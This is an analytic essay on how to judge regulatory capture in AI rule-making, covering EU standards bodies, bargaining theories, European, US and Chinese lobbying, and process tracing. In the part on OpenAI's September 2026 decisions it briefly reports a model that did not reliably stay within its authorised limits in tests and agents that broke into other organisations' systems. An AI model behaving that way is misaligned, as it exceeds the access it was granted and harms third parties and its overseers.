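It is unclear whether any company deliberately delayed the standards. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected it, but they gave no direct evidence. The work was also unusually hard. Engineers had never written EU standards for showing compliance with fundamental rights, and the Commission first requested them before the AI Act was final. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.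 Delay would also have hurt any company that wanted a simple standard quickly so that it could sell its products with less legal risk.

Companies lobbied openly for easier rules, as TRT World notes, and the US government complained too. The late standards gave the Commission a respectable reason to agree. An assessor who looked only at the committee would miss this lobbying, which could have caused a delay even if the standards had been nearly ready.

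The delay was partly the Commission's own choice, because the Act allows it to write its own "common specifications" where suitable standards are missing. These also create a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to write any, though it might issue guidance. Academic experts quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* had recommended using the missed deadline to write common specifications through a more open process.

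In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a JTC 21 member says they think the postponement of the AI Act will do little harm to the rules. The member says that the committee's direction has not changed and that the standards will make compliance clearer but not easier. The member advises companies on compliance, so both the standards and early preparation are good for the member's business.

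### The case for leaving standards to industry

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission points out that the drafters need industry's technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It adds that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, if applied to JTC 21, would shut AI providers out altogether.

Business does not control every important post either. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, convenes the working group on risk and quality management. ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness and helps publish a newsletter about the committee's work. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone with a stake in a CEN or CENELEC member country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, even without belonging to the national standards body. Under Büthe and Mattli's theory, early coordination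 by these groups should help them too.

These arguments justify including companies but not concealing which ones take part. JTC 21's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent, and the internal list shows only the national body that appointed each expert. Publishing employers' names would not remove any engineers from the committee. The committee would lose points on the openness checklist for concealing affiliations and for not publishing its minutes.

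The European Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, because they and their members sell standards. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho replied in an April 2026 letter that the courts had not yet decided whether the public interest could require access to such documents (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). In November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

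As with other technical bodies, skill at measuring a risk does not entitle a standards committee's members to decide how much of it the public should accept. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could meet every requirement in a standard while the harm remained. A committee could partly avoid the problem by standardising how the risk is measured and leaving legislators to set the limit.

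### Telling leadership from capture

Companies will lead most technical committees, so their presence is poor evidence of capture. These signs are more useful:

| What to check | Ordinary industry leadership | Possible capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speakers | Experts disclose their employers, and companies often disagree | Experts from several countries repeat one company's position without disclosing the link |
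| Wording | A duty changes because somebody shows that the test does not work | "Shall" becomes "should" without a technical reason |
| Starting text | Members compare several drafts | Members keep one company's text despite objections that it does not fit the law |
| Timing | Drafting stops at a technical problem that outsiders can recognise | Companies hold up a draft, then cite its absence to postpone a duty |
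| Final check | Public officials have their own experts and sometimes refuse a text | Officials approve whatever arrives |

The evidence of capture in JTC 21 is mixed. The Commission passes the last check, because it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and says its own staff will review the standards. The starting texts are more worrying, since so many came from SC 42. The evidence on who speaks comes mainly from interviews, and nobody has shown that the companies that slowed the drafting also asked for the postponement.

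The wording of a standard is the easiest thing to check. An expert who is a member of both the ISO/IEC committee and its European counterpart, JTC 21, said that lobbying by technology companies often kept ISO/IEC standards to recommendations, which cost companies less than requirements. A European standard that contains only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, so JTC 21 has to write requirements. When JTC 21 publishes a draft for comment, an assessor can compare it with the ISO/IEC text it came from and list each duty that JTC 21 added, weakened or left out. A weakened duty is worth investigating if a company asked for the change and the working group recorded no technical reason.

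## Checking whether home governments act for their own AI companies

An AI company may not need to lobby an international body if its own government will argue its case there. Suppose an American delegate opposes a clause on outside testing that would cost American developers $1 billion a year. Outsiders may conclude that the developers have captured the delegate. But three relations between a state and its companies could lead the delegate to do this:

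- Capture: the companies have led the government to take a position against the public interest that it would not otherwise have taken.
- Shared aims: the government and the companies want the same outcome, each for its own reasons. A finance ministry may want a developer's taxes and jobs even if nobody from the company ever calls.
- State direction: the government uses the companies for its own ends, such as military strength or influence abroad, and the companies go along or have no choice.

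Only capture meets Carpenter and Moss's definition, because under shared aims or state direction the government would have taken the same position without any lobbying. A foreigner harmed by the missing test is equally badly off in all three cases. The remedy differs, because publishing officials' meetings with lobbyists may weaken capture but will not change the position of a government that wants to lead in AI for military reasons.

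| What to look at | Capture | Shared aims | State direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the companies lobbied | The government held another position, or none | It already held this position | It already held this position, and may have told the companies |
| When the two sides disagree | The government usually gives way | Each goes its own way | The companies give way |
| Policy where the companies have no stake | Often quite different | Similar | Follows the same security or foreign-policy goals |

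Disagreements are the most useful evidence, because all three relations look the same while the company and the government want the same thing.

The assessor also has to decide whose public interest counts. A government that opposes testing requirements in order to protect jobs may serve its own voters while harming people in other countries. Judged by the national interest, it has done nothing wrong, even if the international rule falls well short of what the global interest requires.

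### Negotiating at home and abroad

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. At Level I, governments bargain with each other. At Level II, each government needs enough support at home to carry out the deal. Putnam calls this second step ratification, whether or not it involves a vote in parliament. If a summit pledge would fail without the cooperation of AI developers, they are among those who have to ratify it.

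A government's "win-set" is the set of agreements that could win enough support at home. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap. A large win-set therefore makes agreement more likely, but it also lets the other side push for more concessions. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

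A delegate who says "our companies would never accept this" may be overstating the companies' opposition to gain leverage. The companies might really be able to block the deal, or they might have said very little about it. An assessor who accepts the remark without checking could mistake hard bargaining for capture.

The size of the win-set depends partly on what people lose if there is no agreement. Putnam expects self-sufficient countries like the United States to make fewer agreements and to drive harder bargains, because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail. He also expects groups with concentrated stakes, which would include AI companies, to have special influence over ratification.

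A leader's public position can be the opposite of what the leader wants. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national income, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. Schmidt acted reluctant throughout, but officials in his own government had privately argued for a stimulus, and Putnam writes that the chancellor "let himself be pushed". American negotiators sometimes invited foreign governments to press the United States harder to cut its oil imports. An assessor who had read only the speeches would have misjudged what both governments wanted.

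A divided country can be easier to negotiate with than a united one. In one of Putnam's examples, 45% of people prefer deal A to no deal and no deal to deal B, 45% prefer B to no deal and no deal to A, and 10% would accept either, so each deal has 55% support against no deal. If 90% wanted only A, a foreign government could get only A. Similarly, if American companies disagree about whether to have incident reporting or limits on chips, other governments may be able to choose between deals that Congress would pass.

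### Market power

Putnam's theory explains which agreements are possible, but says less about why some countries get their way. The political scientist Beth Simmons addressed this for finance in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001). The United States, and to a lesser extent Britain, dominated world finance so thoroughly that American regulators could change their rules without waiting for anyone. It was cheaper for them to change other countries' rules than to give up their own. What happened next depended on whether other countries gained by copying the new rule and whether their refusal would hurt the dominant country:

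| | Others gain by copying | Others gain by diverging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence would hurt the dominant country | Markets spread the rule, and an international body offers technical help | The dominant country applies political pressure, often through an international body |
| Divergence would do it little harm | The rule spreads without much help | The rule probably doesn't spread |

Bank capital rules belong in the top left cell. A bank from a country with weak rules looked like a risky partner, so other countries had a reason to copy the standard that the United States and Britain had agreed between themselves. By some accounts, Japan, Germany and France accepted it with minor changes because they feared their banks would otherwise fail to meet the rules in New York and London. Simmons concludes that most financial harmonisation in the 1980s and 1990s was not really cooperative,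 because smaller countries adjusted to decisions they had not made.

A strict American licensing rule for AI models would probably belong in the top right cell, because another country could attract developers by not requiring a licence, and a dangerous model released there could harm Americans. But Simmons also counts deregulation as a change a dominant country may make. If the United States regulates AI lightly, strict European rules cost American developers money, which gives the American government a reason to press Europe to relax them.

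Simmons takes the dominant country's choice of rule as given, a product of its domestic politics. If companies had captured that choice in the United States, her framework would explain how American pressure spread the rule abroad, but not how the rule began. Someone assessing an international rule may therefore have to look for capture in Washington.

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, goes further in a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound. It summarises his book *All Politics Is Global*, which argues that governments with large markets, at the time the United States and the EU, write the rules for everyone. Global regulation works when they agree and is incomplete when they don't. Whether they agree depends on how much it would cost their own industries to adjust. They agreed on stricter financial standards after the crises of the 1990s, although their financial sectors were "hardly overjoyed".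 They did not agree on genetically modified crops, and the rest of the world split between the two sets of rules.

Powerful states also change forums when they dislike the result. After developing countries won flexibility on drug patents at the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent terms. Drezner thinks NGOs get headlines and occasional moral victories but have little long-term effect.

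Drezner's theory offers an innocent explanation for weak AI declarations. In a review of *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Jonathan Bach writes that when great powers disagree, they may adopt "sham standards", vague texts that please various groups at home and cannot be enforced. Several summit declarations on AI seem to fit this description.

Bach points out that the theory rests on a few cases from two or three decades, and that agreement becomes less likely as China and India grow. Market size may also be a poor measure of power in AI. The EU has a huge market, but Chatham House finds that the "Brussels effect", in which other countries adopt EU rules, has yet to appear in AI. Control over models and chips may matter more than the number of customers, which would make the United States and China the powers that have to agree.

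### What national interest alone can produce

The laxity model can show how far apart two governments would be if companies had no influence over either. The numbers are again invented. A state receives a share σ of the companies' rents and suffers a share h of the harm, and it counts a dollar of each equally. It therefore chooses r to maximise

σ(2r − r²) − hr²

which gives

r = σ/(σ + h)

State A has 80% of the rents and 20% of the harm, so it prefers r = 0.8. State B has 2% of the rents and 20% of the harm, so it prefers r of about 0.09. The other states share the remaining rents and harm. For the world as a whole, the best rule is r = 0.5.

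If there is no effective rule without an agreement, then r = 1 and State A gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It gets the same at r = 0.6 and less under any stricter rule, so it will refuse anything below 0.6. State B would gain from any reduction in r down to 0.09. Both states prefer 0.8 to 1, but they disagree about going below 0.8, so bargaining ends somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on who bargains better.

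The agreement is therefore laxer than the rule that would be best for the world, even without regulatory capture. If companies persuade state A's officials to count a dollar of rent as two dollars, the officials' preferred rule rises to a laxer 0.89, and the strictest rule they will accept rises to 0.78. A final rule of 0.7 would then be hard to explain by this kind of capture, while a rule of 0.85 would be hard to explain without it. No assessor can measure real rules that precisely, but the model gives a reason not to treat every lax agreement as evidence of lobbying.

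The outcome also depends on what happens if talks fail. If state A could regulate its developers alone, it would set r = 0.8 and refuse any stricter agreement. Chatham House places the United States roughly in this position. State B would have to offer something in return for a stricter agreement, such as access to its market. Putnam found that such package deals made the Bonn agreement possible.

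### Companies without a nationality

Both market-power theory and the national-share model treat an industry as belonging to a country. Lall argues that Basel II does not fit this assumption because it favoured large international banks of any nationality, even at the expense of American regional banks.

He also thinks scholars who explained Basel II as a two-level game misapplied Putnam's theory. The theory predicts an agreement acceptable to a broad coalition at home, because such a coalition has to ratify it. Basel II needed no meaningful ratification, so the banks that reached the regulators first had no broad coalition to satisfy. The official impact studies suggest, though, that a bank's ability to use its own models mattered more than its size.

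The same could happen in AI. A global rule that let developers set their own danger thresholds would suit OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. The American and Chinese delegates might each believe they had defended their national champion, and an assessor who asked only which country had won would miss that large developers in both countries had gained. Comparing the gains of large and small developers within each country, as well as the gains of countries, would help reveal this.

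### France, Germany and Italy in November 2023

The clearest European case concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that the AI Act impose duties on developers of these models. The governments of three of the EU's largest member states then turned against the proposal.

At a meeting of a technical committee of the EU Council on 9 November, opponents spoke against any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributes the change to Germany, France and Italy, "under pressure from national AI companies". The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they asked for

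- a code of conduct in place of rules in the Act, in line with the principles of the G7 Hiroshima process;
- published technical sheets that would describe each model, its intended uses and the results of studies of bias;
- penalties only after repeated breaches of the code.

Rinke reported in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* that the three governments called their approach "mandatory self-regulation" and argued that the risks lie in the application of AI, not in the technology. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, made almost the same argument that month. In a post reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog, Mensch compared foundation models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates although people can write malware in it.

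Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) calls the episode capture and has gathered considerable evidence. Mistral had 22 employees. It met the head of the European Commission's digital department a little over two months after its founding. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, led its lobbying, although France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, it argued that the law should regulate applications, not models. After a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron, the founder of another French AI company wrote that the state had announced a policy based on something he had said the week before.

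This is much better evidence of company action than most accusations of capture provide. The governments' change of position is also consistent with capture. In 2022, while still a minister, O said that Europe needed more AI regulation even if that made its framework different from the American one.

But shared aims also explain a good deal. ChatGPT came out between O's remark and the paper, and European politicians were afraid of missing out on a new industry. By April 2023, officials in Germany's economy ministry were recommending that the ministry make itself visible in AI. Meyer (2023) thought the governments were supporting local companies, not trying to please American ones (*Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). A government that wanted a French or German rival to OpenAI might have welcomed the companies' arguments because it already wanted to believe them.

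The national-share model gives a rough check on this. Suppose France and Germany together would suffer 15% of the harm from a lax rule. To prefer r = 0.8 on national interest alone, they would have to expect 60% of the world's rents from AI, far more than two countries with a couple of small developers could plausibly earn. Either they gave rents extra weight, or they thought that rules on applications would prevent most of the harm. Extra weight on rents would be consistent with capture, but also with a strong wish for technological independence.

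The governments got only part of what they wanted. After 36 hours of talks in December 2023, the EU kept duties for model developers in the law itself. But it dropped most of Parliament's stricter proposals for ordinary models, such as checks on fundamental rights, and applied the heavier duties only to models above a threshold of training computation. Corporate Europe Observatory says that OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the only model to reach it. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable".

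The campaign group also suspects that Mistral did the "dirty work" of large American companies. Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in February 2024. Journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal had been under discussion during the negotiations, but nobody has shown that it was. A threshold that exempted Mistral and caught OpenAI's best model fits a policy of national champions at least as well as it fits the group's suspicion. If the benchmark is preventing serious harm, the case is a plausible example of weak capture, though the governments' motives are not as well documented as the companies' part.

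### American positions in 2025 and 2026

The United States has taken a fairly consistent position on AI rules abroad. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed its scientific panel by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The same month, the United States signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which contains no enforceable commitments.

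US pressure on the EU covers digital rules in general. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said publicly that the government should defend American technology companies against European penalties. The next month, Trump issued a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at those companies. Trump hardly needed persuading, since his first administration had already threatened tariffs over a French digital tax in 2019. The order of events is therefore weak evidence that Zuckerberg influenced him.

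The pressure has probably had some effect. Chatham House lists among the reasons for the EU's retreat towards "competitiveness" fear of an American backlash, industry pressure and worries about growth. It also finds that Britain's government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on winning American investment. Simmons's framework predicts these results when a dominant country's companies lose money from other countries' rules.

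American opposition to the UN panel is weak evidence of capture. The panel can only summarise research, so it places almost no burden on developers, and the US government has also left international bodies in which AI companies have no stake. American pressure on the EU fits capture better, because the rules the US opposes cost particular American companies large sums. But a government could also apply that pressure because it treats those companies' foreign earnings as national income.

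At other times the American government has overruled its companies. It has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, against Nvidia's wishes, and in August 2025 it demanded 15% of the revenue from some of the sales it allowed. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. These look like cases of the state trying to direct companies, and Anthropic's refusal shows that an American company can resist.

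### China's proposals and its developers

China presents itself as the supporter of international rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. An accompanying action plan gave the UN a central role and emphasized open-source AI and help for poorer countries. Chatham House describes China as building its own parallel multilateral systems, which is close to what Drezner means by powerful states choosing their forums.

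Chinese developers would gain from several of these proposals. They publish many open-weight models, and a poorer country that received training and computing from China would probably use those models. The proposals also help the Chinese state by winning it influence in a field where the United States refuses to lead. Because the two interests coincide so closely, a reader can't tell from the plan's text which one motivated the proposals.

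If we judge by who gives way, evidence from inside China mostly suggests that the state directs the companies. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The companies had been testing and ordering the chip, but the government wanted them to use Chinese chips, and it prevailed.

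Chinese companies have some influence over regulation. A draft regulation of April 2023 would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. After a public consultation, the final version required only effective measures to improve the data's truth and accuracy, and it exempted research not offered to the public. Companies and Chinese academics had asked for changes of this kind, and some officials worried about falling behind the United States. Either shared aims or a little capture could explain the result.

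China's resistance to inspections is just as hard to interpret. It protects developers' trade secrets, but a government with military uses for AI would refuse inspections regardless of what its companies wanted. An assessor will often have to leave Chinese cases undecided, because China publishes no lobbying records like those that campaigners used in Germany, and few Chinese journalists could publish such records if they obtained them.

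### When the companies asked for rules and the president refused

In September 2026 the largest American developers and their government disagreed in public. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and pledged to match Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

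By 14 September, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

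If OpenAI and Anthropic had captured the White House, they would presumably have got the policy they asked for. The White House's disagreement with them is therefore evidence against the simplest account, that the government does what the leading developers want.

The companies may have meant what they said. Suppose a three-month pause costs a developer $1 billion if its rivals pause too, and $10 billion if they carry on and take its customers. A developer that thinks the pause would prevent $3 billion of expected damage will not pause alone but will support a rule that binds everybody. Sincere companies in this position would ask for what OpenAI and Anthropic requested. In the laxity model, their rents would peak below r = 1, because a bad enough accident would hurt the industry as well as the public.

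OpenAI also made some real sacrifices. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it shelved the planned release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These decisions are better evidence than an essay, but they followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so fear of lawsuits might have produced the same caution.

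On the strategic reading, a company loses little by asking for a law that the president is certain to refuse. If a binding rule would cost the company $2 billion a year and has a 5% chance of passing, the expected cost of supporting it is $100 million a year. A company preparing to sell shares might easily gain more than that from increased public trust. If the rule did pass, a slowdown would preserve the leading companies' advantage. A single national law could also replace a patchwork of state laws, which every large developer would welcome.

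In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. Sacks was a technology investor, so his accusation, like LeCun's, is only a lead to check.

Both readings could be true of the same company. OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, and a year later OpenAI called for mandatory rules. He may have changed his mind, or the company may have wanted only mild mandatory rules. Support for a particular bill, with a named regulator and penalties, would be more informative than support for regulation in general.

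The president's refusal also has several explanations. He may sincerely believe that slowing down would hand the lead to China. AI investment was supporting the American economy, and midterm elections were weeks away. He had also opposed limits on AI since returning to office, and he rejected Amodei's idea within two days, which left very little time for new lobbying to cause the decision.

That does not rule out influence by the rest of the industry. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), and Nvidia sells more chips when developers train more models. The president's position was closer to these companies' interests than to what OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted, so an assessor should find out whom he and his advisers had met over the previous year. The assessor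 should also find out who drafted the accord. If the companies wrote most of it, they may have asked for binding rules in public while being content with voluntary ones in private.

If the companies are sincere, the split gives a European or Chinese negotiator who wants binding limits possible allies inside the United States. In Putnam's terms, the American win-set may be larger than the president's speeches suggest, because Congress would find it easier to pass an agreement that the main developers supported. The sincere reading would become much more convincing if negotiators produced a text with real penalties and OpenAI and Anthropic then lobbied senators to accept it. If the companies praised the goal but objected to every draft, that would support the strategic reading instead.

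## Testing whether companies caused the outcome

A weak clause might have been just as weak if no company had tried to influence it, even if an assessor has found a closed forum, few organised opponents and a developer on friendly terms with the officials who wrote the text.

Suppose governments write 100 clauses on AI under these conditions. Lobbying weakens 30 of them, and another 30 are weak because governments disagree, run out of time or never wanted a strong rule. An assessor who calls all 60 weak clauses captured will be wrong about half of them. The assessor can't use the conditions to tell the two groups apart, because they were the same for all 100 clauses.

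Records of lobbying have a similar weakness. Companies often seek out officials who already agree with them, because those officials are the most willing to help. Meetings could therefore match favourable decisions almost perfectly even if none of them changed anyone's mind. Carpenter and Moss point out that several generations of scholars have offered evidence that decisions correlate with what an industry wanted, yet capture and its extent remain hard to demonstrate. Carpenter adds in ProMarket that nobody has settled which measurements or warning signs would identify it. The assessor therefore has to compare capture with other explanations of the same clause and look for evidence that fits one better than the rest.

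### Explanations that do not involve capture

Officials may have changed a clause because a company was right. For example, a draft might require developers to publish the full results of every safety test. If a developer objects that some results would teach people how to misuse the model, and officials exempt those results, the company caused the change. But this isn't capture, because the rule has moved closer to the benchmark. A useful check is whether the change goes further than the company's argument justifies. Here, the objection justifies leaving out dangerous details, but not dropping the publication requirement altogether.

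Governments also weaken rules for strategic reasons. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Policymakers fear that China or the United States will dominate AI, so they remove any safeguard that might slow their own country's progress. Abiri thinks this makes countries less secure, but governments can make this mistake without being influenced by companies.

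Checking whether the government held its position before the companies lobbied is less conclusive in AI, because companies also spread the strategic argument. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly warn American policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. An official might already believe this before a meeting about a clause because a lobbyist made the argument a year earlier, so the assessor should also find out where the belief came from.

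Dates can mislead as well. On 11 February 2025, the European Commission announced that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. JD Vance gave his speech against excessive regulation in Paris on the same day. A writer for Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, found the timing troubling and asked whether the Commission was following the American agenda. Perhaps it was, but the speech itself can hardly have caused the decision, because officials need weeks to prepare a work programme that withdraws several proposals. The Commission said it was withdrawing the directive because it foresaw no agreement on it. Its internal drafts from December and January would be much better evidence of its reasons than the date of the announcement.

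Negotiators may simply lack time or staff. One of Wei and colleagues' experts described how Facebook let advertisers target housing advertisements by race. The expert thought regulators let technology companies break old rules, sometimes for ten years, because enforcement officials did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act.

If haste is the explanation, vague wording should appear throughout a text, including in clauses that companies don't care about. Suppose a text has 20 clauses, eight of which would cost developers money, and ten of the 20 end up vague. If the vagueness fell at random, about four of the ten vague clauses would be costly, and the chance that all eight costly clauses would be vague is about 1 in 2,800. Vagueness isn't random in practice, because governments argue most about the clauses that cost money, but if all eight were vague, haste would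 be a poor explanation on its own.

A rule can also favour large companies because the regulator is careful. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that approves products such as new drugs, learns about them over time and faces varying political pressure. The model assumes that some consumers organise better than others and that producers do not organise at all, but larger, older producers still do better in it. Companies that submit more applications can expect faster approval and a better chance of it, and the first company to enter a market can expect a shorter wait than later ones.

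A simplified example, which leaves out the political pressure in Carpenter's model, shows one way this might happen. A licensing body approves an AI model once it is at least 95% sure that the model is safe. Safe models always pass its monthly test and unsafe models pass half the time, so each pass doubles the odds that a model is safe. An established developer with a good record starts at odds of 4 to 1 and reaches 32 to 1, or about 97%, after three passes. A newcomer starts at 1 to 1 and needs five passes, so it waits two months longer even though nobody has lobbied.

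If the body is learning from experience, a developer's advantage should depend on its safety record. A newcomer that has released several safe models should catch up, and an established developer should lose its advantage if its agents have broken into other organisations' systems. If it keeps the three-month route after such an incident, caution no longer explains the difference. An assessor should also be careful with approval rates, because experienced companies may drop their weak products before applying.

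Clive Briault, a former British regulator, called his chapter in the book edited by Pagliari "Regulatory Capture, Political Dominance or Collective Intellectual Failure?" Collective intellectual failure could mean that officials and companies made the same mistake, such as trusting a safety test that misses the real danger. A developer that relied on the test to protect its own systems probably believed in it. The company did not share the mistake if its engineers were writing to each other that the test was useless while its lobbyists recommended it.

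### Tracing one imagined clause

Political scientists use process tracing to choose between explanations of a single event. The researcher reconstructs the steps that led to the outcome and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true.

A hoop test is a condition that an explanation must meet to remain plausible. If companies caused a change, they or somebody acting for them must have reached officials before it happened. Failing this test rules out the explanation, but passing it proves little, because companies contact officials all the time. Smoking-gun evidence, such as an email in which a minister admits to dropping a clause only to please a developer, would nearly settle the matter. Ministers rarely write such emails, so failing to find one means little.

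In an imaginary agreement, the March draft says that developers "shall" give a public institute access to each new frontier model 30 days before release. The June text says they "should consider" giving access "where appropriate". The assessor begins by treating four explanations as equally likely, at 25% each, and then finds three things:

1. The June wording matches a letter that a trade association of AI developers sent to delegations in April.
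2. Delegates refused a cheaper version of the duty that would have covered only the five largest developers.
3. The government that proposed the change had told its delegate to support the 30-day duty. It reversed that instruction two days after meeting developers, and its files contain no new technical evidence.

Each cell in the table below shows how likely the finding would be if the explanation were true, followed by the explanation's probability after the assessor takes the finding into account. The likelihoods are invented.

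| Finding | Company pressure | A good argument | State strategy | Too little time or staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied wording | 60%, giving 33% | 40%, giving 22% | 30%, giving 17% | 50%, giving 28% |
| Cheaper version refused | 60%, giving 51% | 30%, giving 17% | 60%, giving 25% | 10%, giving 7% |
| Reversal after the meeting | 50%, giving 87% | 10%, giving 6% | 5%, giving 4% | 10%, giving 2% |

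To update the figures, the assessor multiplies each explanation's previous probability by the probability of the new evidence if that explanation were true, then divides each result by the sum of all four. Copied wording changes the figures little, because officials borrow a letter's text when they agree with it and also when they are tired and facing a deadline. The refusal of the cheaper version counts heavily against the lack-of-staff explanation, since officials could have managed five developers. The reversal matters most because the other three explanations make it unlikely.

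If the third finding had instead been a paper from the previous year in which the government already opposed compulsory access, the likelihoods might be 5%, 10%, 60% and 10%. The probability of state strategy would then rise to 76% and that of company pressure would fall to 13%, even with the copied letter and the refusal still in the file.

An assessor should not publish a figure like 87%, because a critic could reasonably choose other likelihoods. The exercise is still useful because the assessor has to explain why a finding fits one explanation better than another, preferably before opening the files. It treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, although a government short of staff may also be under pressure from companies. Showing that companies caused the change satisfies only part of the three-part test, because the June text must also be worse for the public than the benchmark.

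### What researchers have measured

Researchers who study AI companies' influence have mostly described what the companies do, using three kinds of evidence: interviews, news reports and official documents.

Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is private. They showed experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI. The experts named these most often:

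- agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss (15 of 17 interviews);
- advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13);
- academic capture, in which companies shape research through funding, jobs and access to computing (10);
- information management, meaning the withholding or selective release of information (9).

One expert said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Only one expert mentioned companies overwhelming officials with information.

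These counts show which practices the experts thought important, but not which ones changed a rule. The interviewers designed their questions to uncover industry tactics, and their table may have prompted some of the answers. They did not choose experts at random, and they contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Even so, most of the experts did not think American policy was captured, so they distinguished influence from capture.

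In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues coded 100 news articles against a list of 27 mechanisms. They drew 25 articles from a collection that researchers had shared with one another and 75 from Reuters, published around the British, Seoul and Paris summits and the final talks on the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate or knowledge, and breaking or stretching existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. Companies and officials most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that it threatens the national interest.

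Two people coded each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, their choices did not overlap at all. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped instances on which they could not agree. Another team might well have reached a different total.

Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure the extent of capture or show whether the mechanisms affected any rule. Their list of mechanisms is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. It includes governments that adopt the industry's way of describing an issue, so a ministry that had opposed regulation for its own strategic reasons could count as an instance. A developer that ignores copyright law also counts, although it has broken a rule without changing it. At least one mechanism appeared in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles (85%),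 so finding a mechanism is not enough to separate captured rules from the others.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments sent to 10 US federal agencies in 40 dockets on AI. A docket is the file an agency keeps for each proposal or request for information. After removing short comments and copies from mass campaigns, Tran and colleagues used an AI model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

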